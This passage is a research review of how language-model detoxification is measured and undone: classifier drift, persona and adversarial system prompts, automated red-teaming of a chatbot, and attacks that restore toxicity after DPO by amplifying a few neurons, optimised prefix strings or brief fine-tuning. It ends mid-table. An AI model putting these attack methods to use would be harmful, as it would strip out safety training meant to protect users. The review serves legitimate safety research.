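Comparing two models also requires scoring both with the same classifier. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which makes sense because slurs and coded insults change, but users couldn't keep using an older version. Jigsaw also said it could not announce every update.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored all of RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper describes this as a 49% reduction, but the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

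The full sentences changed even more.

| Toxicity score of the full sentence | 2020 | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 and above | 25,000 | 5,228 |

Many of the old scores were clearly wrong. The opening of a sentence defining arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and one about an Indian technology company fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Most of the largest increases were for prompts with swearwords inside longer compound words, which the older version had missed.

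The results on "toxic prompts" from 2020 to 2022 therefore include thousands of prompts that a better classifier rates as harmless. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations from the 2020 study but kept the old prompt labels, the models looked less toxic. When they rescored the prompts as well, measured toxicity went back up, especially on toxic prompts, because that group no longer included the harmless ones. Later papers usually combined new continuation scores with old prompt labels, which makes models look safer than they are on truly toxic prompts.

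Rankings changed as well. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, had scored 37 of them at different times over about six months. Rescoring the same text changed the share of toxic output for 13 models and the rank of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored published continuations from detoxified versions of GPT-2. One method, UDDIA, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.332 when it came out in late 2022, and 0.236 when they rescored the same text a few months later. DAPT's scores fell more than those of most other methods, so it compared better with them than it had in 2021. Because Perspective's updates affected scores unevenly, multiplying old results by a constant can't correct them.

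### A table in which fine-tuning adds toxicity

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026; first posted in November 2025) lists a toxicity probability of 0.254 for untreated GPT-2 Large and 0.360 for DAPT. Taken at face value, DAPT's fine-tuning on clean text made the model about 42% more likely to produce toxic text (calculated). PPLM, at 0.518, appears to have doubled the probability.

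The same figures are in Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, an earlier paper from the same group. Its appendix explains that the results for DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts come from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper. The numbers match exactly:

| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic prompts | 2021 table | 2025 and 2026 tables |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 0.360 |
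| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.518 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.128 |

Only the untreated model has a new score. Weng and colleagues don't explain in the appendix where it came from, but they almost certainly generated new text, because the model's perplexity and diversity also differ slightly from the 2021 values, and rescoring old text would have changed neither. They used the same kind of prompts, sampling method and number of tries as Liu and colleagues, so the score most likely fell from 0.520 to 0.254 because Perspective had begun to give similar text lower toxicity scores.

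The fair comparison is between the two 2021 figures, which show that DAPT lowered toxicity. If Perspective's updates cut the toxic rate per try by the same factor for DAPT as for the untreated model, DAPT would now score roughly 0.16 (calculated). Its true score may be lower, because it improved more than most methods did when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them.

The mismatch also casts doubt on some of the newer methods' reported gains over older ones. The group's own method, TRACE, steers the model at each step by estimating how toxic the whole continuation is likely to become. Its best version scored 0.016. Quark, a reinforcement-learning method, has a score of 0.035, which the group took from a 2022 paper. If later updates had halved Quark's toxic rate per try, it would score about 0.018, so it's unclear from the table which method is better. The comparison with the untreated model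 is sound because both results are new. The comparison with DPO, a form of preference training that scored 0.026, is also sound because the group ran DPO itself.

Readers could also misread the 2026 paper's summary, which reports a fall in "average toxicity" from 0.254 to 0.015. The full table in the appendix shows that these figures are toxicity probabilities.

TRACE learned to identify toxicity from Perspective's scores and was then evaluated with Perspective. DAPT is circular in the same way, because its training text was selected using Perspective's scores. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this rewards models for matching the classifier's errors instead of exposing those errors. A model trained to avoid a topic that Perspective wrongly flags gets a better score without being any less abusive. Welbl and colleagues' human ratings suggest that most of the measured improvement is nonetheless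 real, at least until toxicity becomes rare.

### The end of Perspective

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for larger quotas after February 2026.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to score or flag text when evaluating language models, and 29 used it to filter training data. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements or score a new model on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check how closely a replacement classifier agrees with Perspective, but not to find out how Perspective would have scored new text.

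Old results can still be compared with new ones if the researchers published the text their models wrote, as Gehman and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did. Anyone can score that text and a new model's output with the same new classifier. If a paper reported only average scores, someone would have to train its model again to make the comparison.

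## 2022–2025: instructions, personas, conversations and languages that bring toxicity back

GPT-2 only continues text, so researchers had to prompt it with an unfinished sentence or an optimised string to get abusive text. Later models follow instructions, so a user can ask for an insult, tell the model to play an unpleasant character, or argue with it until it answers rudely, all of which are context-setting prompts. Developers had trained most of these newer models to be safer than GPT-2, but the training made some hostile prompts work better.

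### InstructGPT under three instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Their method had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on a set of about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
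3. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of answers that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. Avoiding toxic text was only one of the aims, though OpenAI chose contractors partly for their skill at spotting harmful output.

The researchers tested toxicity with 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly over the toxicity scale. They ran each prompt with no instruction, with an instruction to complete the sentence politely and respectfully, and with one to complete it "using maximally biased and offensive language". They scored only the most probable continuation for each run with Perspective and averaged the scores, so the results cannot be compared with toxicity probabilities measured over 25 tries.

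| Model, 175 billion weights | Respectful instruction | No instruction | Offensive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.285 |
| After stage 1 only | 0.199 | 0.211 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.400 |

With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 16% below GPT-3's (calculated). The paper's summary reports about 25% fewer toxic outputs, but that figure is based on a count of outputs, not average scores. With no instruction, the two models were equally toxic. With the offensive instruction, InstructGPT scored 40% higher than GPT-3 (also calculated). Human ratings on 1,729 prompts also showed that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and equally toxic without it.

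On the standard sentence-continuation test, this training did not make GPT-3 less toxic. It made the model respond much more strongly to what the prompt asked for. The gap in toxicity between the offensive and respectful instructions was 0.052 for GPT-3 and 0.204 for InstructGPT, about four times as wide. The versions with 6 billion weights differed even more, with gaps of 0.029 for GPT-3 and 0.308 for InstructGPT. In the smallest models (1.3 billion weights), the gap only doubled, and InstructGPT was barely more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive (0.263 against 0.250).

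### Why the same training gives both results

The third stage maximises the reward $r(x, y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that the stage started from, $\pi_0$. The strength of the penalty is $\beta$, which OpenAI set at 0.02. Leaving aside an extra term described below, the best possible solution is a standard result:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

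At its optimum, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. If one answer's reward is 0.05 higher than another's, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of about 12 (calculated). Real training stops well short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction.

The reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer. An insult can get a low reward after a request for politeness and a high one after a request for an insult, so the same training can make it rarer in one context and more common in another. DAPT does not build in this dependence, because its clean documents contain no instructions followed by compliant responses.

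OpenAI's labelling rules encouraged models to comply with harmful requests, because contractors judging training answers were told to put helpfulness first even in those cases. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. For the final evaluation, they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead.

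The table supports this account. After stage 1, which used only worked examples, the offensive instruction raised toxicity to 0.256, a smaller increase than for GPT-3. Toxicity under the same instruction reached 0.400 after the model had also trained on the contractors' preferences. The comparison is imperfect because the stage 1 model's continuations fitted the prompts worst and raters liked them least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model wrote very short or degenerate text, which would also lower its toxicity score.

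In the third stage of InstructGPT's training, OpenAI mixed in some of GPT-3's original next-word training to stop the model losing skills such as translation. That text had not been filtered for toxicity, but it was not what made InstructGPT obey the offensive instruction, since a version trained without it scored 0.427 under the same instruction.

The formula also implies that such training, even when ideal, can suppress toxicity but not remove it. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is always greater than zero, so any answer that $\pi_0$ could write keeps some probability, however low its reward.

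### Personas and system prompts

Chatbots usually receive a system prompt before the user's first message. The company running the service writes this prompt to set the model's role and tone for the whole conversation, and users normally don't see it.

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) used the system prompt to give ChatGPT a persona. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human feedback, much as it had trained InstructGPT. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to speak exactly like a named person or type of person, and tried 90 of these personas. For each one, they asked it about 123 entities, such as genders and races, and had it complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts.

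Some personas made ChatGPT up to six times as toxic as it was by default, though a typical persona had a smaller effect. Toxicity varied widely across personas and depended strongly on the opinion ChatGPT expressed of the person it was imitating. It was also more toxic about some groups than others. The model supplied the insults and the groups from what it had learned about the person, since the instruction mentioned neither.

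*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested more hostile system prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback. With ordinary task prompts, the toxicity probability of both models stayed below 32%, so the training had worked well by the usual measure. With adversarial system prompts, it reached nearly 100%, even when the sentence to be completed was non-toxic. Pretrained models without such training scored lower.

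If the researchers took the usual 25 tries and all prompts were equally risky, 32% corresponds to a toxic rate of about 1.5% per try, and 99% to about 17% (calculated). Changing one piece of text therefore raised the rate per try at least tenfold, but "nearly 100%" doesn't have to mean that almost every reply was abusive.

GPT-4 was more toxic than GPT-3.5 under these prompts, probably because it follows instructions more closely, including harmful ones. This fits the InstructGPT results, in which the larger models responded much more to the instruction to be offensive than the smallest did.

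### When is an insult on request a failure?

A model that writes an insult when instructed to can still count as a failure of detoxification, depending on what the developer claimed and who wrote the instruction.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow the user's wishes and chose to let it comply with harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues point out that abusive text has legitimate uses, such as training a better toxicity classifier. Early in the project they asked contractors to mark potentially harmful outputs, but they stopped because this required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

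*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) suggests that ordinary requests rarely lead to toxic text. It scored the toxicity of 52,002 pairs of instructions and answers from Alpaca-GPT4, a public collection of everyday tasks with answers written by GPT-4. Only 13 pairs, or about one in 4,000, scored above 0.5. The prompts with the most toxic answers included requests for an aggressive conversation, an alliterative insult, and a word to replace "stupid", a vocabulary question that the classifier mistook for abuse. ChatGPT consistently gave toxic replies to prompts that asked for insults. A developer could reasonably ignore all of these cases, since the person reading the insult asked for it.

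The objection that the model is only obeying instructions fails when the person reading the output did not write them. *DecodingTrust* considers an intruder who alters the system prompt of someone else's chatbot, so that a user who types a harmless sentence gets abuse back. The model is still obeying instructions, but the developer presumably promised non-toxic output to the user.

The objection is also weak when the instruction didn't ask for abuse. Telling ChatGPT to talk like a certain person asks for a style, and a parody of a rude politician can be quite accurate without attacking an ethnic group. The objection is stronger for personas so closely tied to hatred that any faithful imitation would be toxic.

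The objection that the insult was requested is irrelevant to the claim that fine-tuning removed toxicity. That claim is about whether the model can write an insult, not whether it should, so a requested insult disproves it as well as an unprovoked one does.

Hostile instructions are a poor way to rank models by how much toxicity they have left, because the score depends on how well a model follows instructions as well as on what it can write. GPT-3 scored lower than InstructGPT because it largely ignored the instruction, which doesn't show that it was less able to write insults. A low score from a small model may likewise mean only that the model didn't understand the request, so a researcher would have to check that it follows harmless instructions about style before treating the score as a success.

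### Questions that don't ask for abuse

Some prompts draw out offensive replies without requesting them. The best evidence comes from two studies of chatbots that had no detoxifying fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well fine-tuning protects against such prompts.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights. Its only protection was a handwritten prompt, placed before every conversation, that described how the chatbot should talk. The researchers used a second copy of Gopher to write the test questions and a classifier trained on hostile conversations to judge the replies. They had tried Perspective but found it inaccurate because it ignored earlier turns of the conversation.

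They first gave the question writer only the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Then they fine-tuned the question writer with reinforcement learning, as in InstructGPT's third stage, but gave higher rewards for questions that drew more offensive replies from the chatbot. The best version drew offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions.

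This is an adaptive attack in readable English, since the question writer trained against the chatbot it was attacking. It needed only the chatbot's replies, not its weights, so the same method would work on a commercial model. But the most successful version found essentially one trick, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. That version had a looser penalty for drifting from ordinary questions, which made its questions more effective but less varied. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human attackers.

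Only 2.3% of the first batch of questions were offensive themselves. That share rose to at most 19% after reinforcement learning, compared with 36% for questions written by human attackers. The objection that the user asked for an insult has little force here, because a question about superpowers is not a request for abuse. Some of the offensive replies nearly copied the training data, including a joke about dyslexic people that appears there 546 times and that the chatbot told in answer to harmless questions.

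Perez and colleagues also let the two models talk for up to 16 turns, generating 4,000 conversations for each method. In the hostile versions, they prompted the question writer to provoke the chatbot subtly. In the neutral version, they gave both models the chatbot's own well-behaved prompt. In every hostile version, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, so a test that stops after one reply would miss the increase.

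They also found that a reply was more likely to be offensive when the conversation already contained more offensive replies, and they recommend ending such conversations early. This is weaker evidence than it seems that one offensive reply leads to another, because some conversations may be riskier from the start. Suppose that 90% of conversations carry a 2% risk per reply, 10% carry a 50% risk, and no reply affects any other. The first reply would be offensive 6.8% of the time, but a reply that followed an offensive one would be offensive 37% of the time, because most conversations with an offensive reply are the risky ones. The overall rise in offensive replies during conversations is better evidence that context matters, although a quarter of the conversations ended early, which could have changed the proportion of risky ones among those that continued.

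Mehrabi and colleagues' natural-sounding triggers work in a similar way on DialoGPT. The attacker spoke on the third turn of a ten-turn conversation. Starting from a neutral or a sensitive subject made little difference, so the provocation seems to have mattered more than the topic. When the researchers played the attacker themselves, they succeeded 10% of the time.

The measured effect of their defence, which hides the words that provoked a toxic reply, also depends heavily on the scorer. Three classifiers scored the same text from one round of the defence on GPT-2 with all the RealToxicityPrompts prompts. The number of toxic outputs fell by 81% according to the classifier that the defence itself uses, by 31% according to Perspective and by 23% according to the third classifier.

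### Newer models with and without instruction training

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) allows a comparison of models before and after this kind of training. Meta and Mistral each published a base model, which only continues text, and an "instruct" version trained further to follow requests. Meta also trained its instruct version to refuse harmful requests. The table gives the probability of toxic output, based on Perspective's scores.

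| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 4.7% | 79.3% |

For Llama, the extra training cut the probability of at least one toxic continuation by 87% on non-toxic prompts but by only 36% on toxic ones (calculated). As in the 2020 results, much of the difference arises because this probability can't exceed 100%. If the researchers drew 25 continuations per prompt and the prompts within each group were equally risky, the toxic rate per continuation fell by 88% on non-toxic prompts and 76% on toxic ones. For Mistral, the falls would be 80% and 68%.

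These results differ from InstructGPT's, which showed no improvement without a respectful instruction. This is probably because developers had by then started to train models to refuse, as Ouyang and colleagues had suggested, but the two tests also used different prompts and sampling. Both newer models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so their results may be a poor guide to the chatbots of 2026.

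### Does detoxification in one language carry over to others?

Most of the clean text and nearly all the test prompts so far were in English. A user who writes in another language might get around the training without meaning to.

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, tested whether detoxifying a model in one language also makes it less toxic in others, using nine languages and four multilingual models. Their dataset paired toxic sentences with neutral rewrites that kept the meaning. They fine-tuned a model on 300 neutral sentences in one language, asked it to complete toxic sentences in all nine, and scored the completions with Perspective.

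The table covers one of the models, Aya Expanse, an eight-billion-weight chat model from the Canadian company Cohere. Scores are averages out of 100. The "after" column is calculated from the published changes.

| Language of the clean text | Same language, before | Same language, after | Average change, all nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 22.4 | 14.0 | −9.8 |
| German | 20.3 | 17.6 | −8.9 |
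| Arabic | 19.1 | 16.8 | −1.9 |
| Amharic | 15.5 | 11.1 | −1.2 |
| Russian | 19.1 | 20.0 | −0.5 |
| English | 30.3 | 28.6 | +2.2 |
| Ukrainian | 22.7 | 29.5 | +2.4 |
| Chinese | 22.4 | 37.8 | +7.4 |
| Hindi | 27.7 | 34.6 | +8.4 |

Training on clean Spanish or German text made the model less toxic in every language tested, while clean Chinese text made it more toxic in every language, including Chinese. Across all 81 combinations of training and test language, toxicity fell in 41 and rose in 40, and it fell by only 0.2 points on average (own calculation). For this model, the outcome depended almost entirely on the language of the training text.

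Beniwal and colleagues conclude that detoxification carries over best between languages that share a script and are well represented in the model's original training data. The results for Aya Expanse don't fit this well. The largest improvement was in Hindi after training on German, which uses a different script. English shares its alphabet with German and Spanish, yet training on clean English text made the model slightly more toxic in both. Training on clean Spanish text lowered toxicity in English by 16.8 points, compared with 1.8 for clean English text.

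With 300 test sentences and scores that typically vary by about 25 points, a difference of up to four points in these figures could be chance (own calculation), but the changes for Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and German are much larger. Perspective was the only scorer, and it may be less accurate in some languages. That could distort comparisons between test languages, but it is less likely to explain why scores on the same test sentences improved after Spanish training and worsened after Chinese.

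It is unclear why clean text would make a model more toxic even in the text's own language. The neutral sentences are possibly polite rewrites of hostile comments, so they may keep the hostile subject and attitude without the swearing. Wang and colleagues similarly found in 2022 that comments people had labelled non-toxic made a model slightly more toxic. Another possible explanation is that Aya Expanse was already a chat model with some training in how to answer safely, and 300 raw sentences with no instructions may have partly undone that training. Beniwal and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Repeating the experiment with neutral text that had never been toxic, such as encyclopedia articles, would help to tell them apart.

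## 2024–2026: optimised prompts and internal probes against detoxified models

Prompts can reveal that a detoxified model still writes abusive text, but not what the training changed inside the network. From 2024, researchers compared individual neurons in models before and after detoxification. They mostly studied preference training, which uses pairs of clean and toxic text, rather than training on clean text alone. Their findings suggested that the abusive output was easy to restore, and in 2026 another group designed a detoxification method meant to prevent that.

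### Finding toxicity inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked on GPT-2 Medium, the size that PPLM's designers had used. As GPT-2 reads a text, it keeps a list of 1,024 numbers for each token. Call this list the state, $x$. Each of the network's 24 layers updates the state, partly through 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the current state, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the state in proportion to that response:

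$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x \cdot k_i)$$

The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. If a neuron's value is similar to the vector that represents a word, the neuron makes that word more likely whenever it responds.

Lee and colleagues located toxicity in four steps:

1. They trained a linear classifier to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, using only GPT-2's last-layer state averaged over each comment. On held-out comments from a set of 561,808, it was right 94% of the time. Its weights form a direction, $W$, that stands for toxicity.
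2. They compared $W$ with the values of all the neurons and kept the 128 neurons whose values pointed most nearly the same way.
3. They listed the words that these neurons make more likely. Some neurons favour swearwords, others favour insults about a person's character, and others favour sexual terms.
4. While GPT-2 was writing, they subtracted one toxic direction from its last-layer state.

Subtracting the direction was necessary because a classifier can pick up patterns that the model never uses when it writes. Subtracting it made the output much less toxic, so GPT-2 does use the direction. The test prompts were 1,199 of the challenging prompts from 2020, and the toxicity scores are averages from Perspective.

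| GPT-2 Medium | Average toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Direction $W$ subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| One neuron's value subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| After preference training | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After preference training, seven keys multiplied by ten | 0.458 | 23.3 |

### What preference training changed

Lee and colleagues trained the model with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs pairs of continuations for the same prompt. They took 24,576 sentences from Wikipedia and used GPT-2's own most probable continuation as the clean member of each pair. For the toxic member, they ran PPLM in reverse, so that it steered GPT-2 towards abuse. For a clean continuation $y_+$ and a toxic one $y_-$ of prompt $x$, the loss is

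$$\ell = -\log \text{sigmoid}(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ is a constant. This loss directly lowers the probability of toxic text, which DAPT's loss does not.

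However, the pressure on the model, $\beta(1 - \text{sigmoid}(\beta\Delta))$, fades quickly as $\Delta$ grows. At $\beta = 0.5$, which a later study used for the same model, it drops to about 1% of its starting strength once $\Delta$ reaches 10. The toxic continuation is then about 22,000 times less likely, relative to the clean one, than it was before training. Spread evenly over 20 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.65 per token (all calculated). Training can therefore nearly stop while each toxic word is still fairly likely.

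After DPO, every set of weights in the network had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic neurons' values barely changed, but the neurons responded less. Lee and colleagues traced this to many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together shifted the network's internal state away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. They describe DPO as bypassing the toxic neurons without removing them.

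One example is the 2020 prompt in which the writer starts to think that a woman is "full of" something. Untreated GPT-2 gives the usual obscenity as its most probable next word. After DPO, the most probable word is "it", but the obscenity is still the third most probable, so greedy decoding would miss the obscenity.

### Restoring toxicity through seven neurons

To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues took the seven of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 neurons whose values were closest to the toxicity direction and multiplied their keys by ten. This raised average toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, almost exactly the untreated model's score, without reducing general language quality. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, but no toxic training text.

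Lee and colleagues say that larger keys enlarge the region of states that trigger the toxic neurons. By their formula, though, multiplying a key by ten can't change whether $x \cdot k_i$ is positive, so it should mainly make each response about ten times stronger. The formula omits a constant that GPT-2 adds inside $g$, so the region may also grow somewhat.

Stronger responses from these neurons would probably make untreated GPT-2 more toxic as well. The paper's main text doesn't include that control, so the match between 0.458 and 0.453 may be a coincidence. The experiment is good evidence that the trained model still contains working mechanisms for writing abuse, but weaker evidence about how DPO had suppressed them.

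### How much of the effect comes from toxic neurons?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that second point on four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier study, co-wrote. In each untreated model, they set the responses of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their average level after DPO. If DPO works by quieting toxic neurons, this change alone should reproduce most of its effect. They scored the output with Detoxify, another toxicity classifier.

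| Model | Untreated | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

In every model, most of the effect came from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changed the responses of neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the model's internal state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the improvement is the difference between two large opposing effects. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity have value vectors that point away from it, and DPO made these neurons respond more.

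They then copied only the helpful changes into the untreated models. This lowered toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.138 in Mistral, both below the DPO results. Llama reached 0.278 and Gemma 0.260, slightly higher than with DPO. The selection method partly explains the result, because they chose these neurons for having moved in the right direction. But they also reproduced the effect without using the DPO model. Changing the responses of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in the direction that opposes toxicity, matched or beat DPO on all four models, though the output matched real Wikipedia text slightly less well.

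The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Strongly amplifying seven neurons can outweigh a slight shift spread over a hundred thousand, even if DPO barely relied on those seven. Both groups also agree that the model keeps the ability to write toxic text. Their disagreement matters more to a developer who hopes to remove that ability by deleting the responsible neurons. Yang and colleagues' evidence suggests that no small group of neurons is responsible for most of DPO's effect, so this probably wouldn't work.

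They conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back. Their experiments make this plausible, but they didn't attack the trained models to confirm it.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to fine-tuning on clean text alone (DAPT), because neither group looked inside a DAPT model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are small and scattered because preference training keeps the model close to the original. DAPT has no such constraint, so it may change the weights more, and in fewer places.

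### Toxicity after harmless fine-tuning

If detoxification rests on many small changes, later training for an unrelated purpose might accidentally undo it. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested this on six small models whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions and avoid abuse. They trained each model with one pass through Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 instructions with answers, which covers tasks such as summarising and answering questions and has no deliberately added toxic text.

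They then ran 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts and 1,000 of its most toxic. The table shows the share of toxic replies, with one reply per prompt.

| Model | Before any instruction training | As released by the developer | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
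| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models. In Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 2B, it returned most of the way to its level before their developers' safety work, and Gemma 2B became more toxic than its original version. The exception, Llama 2, had the highest rate to begin with, so there was less improvement from its developer's training to undo.

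The classifier detects hate speech against groups, which is narrower than what Perspective measures, so these percentages are not comparable with those in earlier experiments. Hawkins and colleagues always took each model's most probable reply, so they probably undercounted abuse from all of the models.

### Trying to erase the difference between toxic and clean text

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to go beyond suppression. Their method, REPO, uses Lee and colleagues' pairs of toxic and clean continuations, but it trains on the model's internal states as well as its output:

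1. Attach a small classifier to the last layer before the output, and train it to tell whether each token's state came from a toxic continuation or a clean one.
2. Train the language model to make this classifier fail, by reversing the sign of the gradient that flows back from it.
3. At the same time, penalise the language model if its next-word predictions on clean text drift from those of the original.

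With $L_{\text{clean}}$ for the penalty on drift, $L_{\text{class}}$ for the classifier's error, and $\alpha$ for the balance between them, the language model minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{clean}} - (1-\alpha) L_{\text{class}}$$

A model computes its next-word logits as a linear function of its last hidden state. If that state were the same after an abusive opening as after a clean one, the next-word probabilities would also be the same, and the model could not continue the abuse.

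REPO only has to make the states indistinguishable to one small classifier. In tests by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues on the smallest GPT-2, average toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 0.512 to 0.240 with a one-layer classifier and to 0.191 with a two-layer one. How much REPO erases thus depends on how good the classifier is at finding differences, and a larger one might find some that remain.

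The same model could also still predict toxic text to some degree. Its perplexity on the toxic continuations rose from 18 to 71, meaning it assigned them much lower probability than before, but guessing evenly among all tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000.

### The optimised string

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO with DPO and three other methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of toxic continuations. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the internal states for toxic text towards a random direction. Circuit breakers aim to interrupt the internal processing that leads to harmful output.

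They then attacked all five treated models by placing an optimised string before the prompt. The 2019 search looked for strings that made racist words more likely, whereas this one looks for strings that make the treated model's internal states resemble those of the original, so the attacker needs the weights of both. Earlier work on triggers lacked an adaptive attack of this kind, though the models attacked here had learned from toxic and clean text together, not from clean text alone.

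The table shows average toxicity on the challenging prompts before and after the attack. The share lost is calculated as the part of the treatment's improvement that the attack undid. Untreated GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and untreated Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

| Treatment | GPT-2 Medium, before and after | Share lost | Gemma 2B, before and after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206, 0.208 | 1% | 0.215, 0.217 | 1% |
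| DPO | 0.224, 0.660 | 151% | 0.244, 0.269 | 10% |
| NPO | 0.230, 0.347 | 41% | 0.439, 0.472 | 70% |
| RMU | 0.363, 0.389 | 17% | 0.356, 0.358 | 2% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332, 0.393 | 34% | 0.412, 0.428 | 22% |

On GPT-2 Medium, the REPO and DPO models scored almost the same with natural prompts, at 0.206 and 0.224. After the attack, the DPO model was about three times as toxic as the REPO model.

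The attacked DPO model's toxicity score of 0.660 was also higher than GPT-2's before any treatment, so the string must have done more than restore the original behaviour. The paper doesn't report how toxic the untreated model became with an optimised string, a comparison that would have shown how much protection DPO still gave.

RMU's results need careful interpretation because the method damaged the model's writing. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues report that the model produced largely unintelligible text after toxic prompts. Its perplexity on toxic continuations was about 2,080.

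### Ten toxic examples

Two other kinds of attack worked better against REPO. One is relearning, in which the attacker trains the treated model a little further. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues did this with either ten toxic examples or a larger number of clean ones (1,000 according to the main text, 100 according to the appendix). The other computes the average difference between the original and treated models' internal states, then cancels it as the treated model generates text. The table gives average toxicity for GPT-2 Medium on the challenging prompts.

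| | REPO | DPO | NPO | RMU | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
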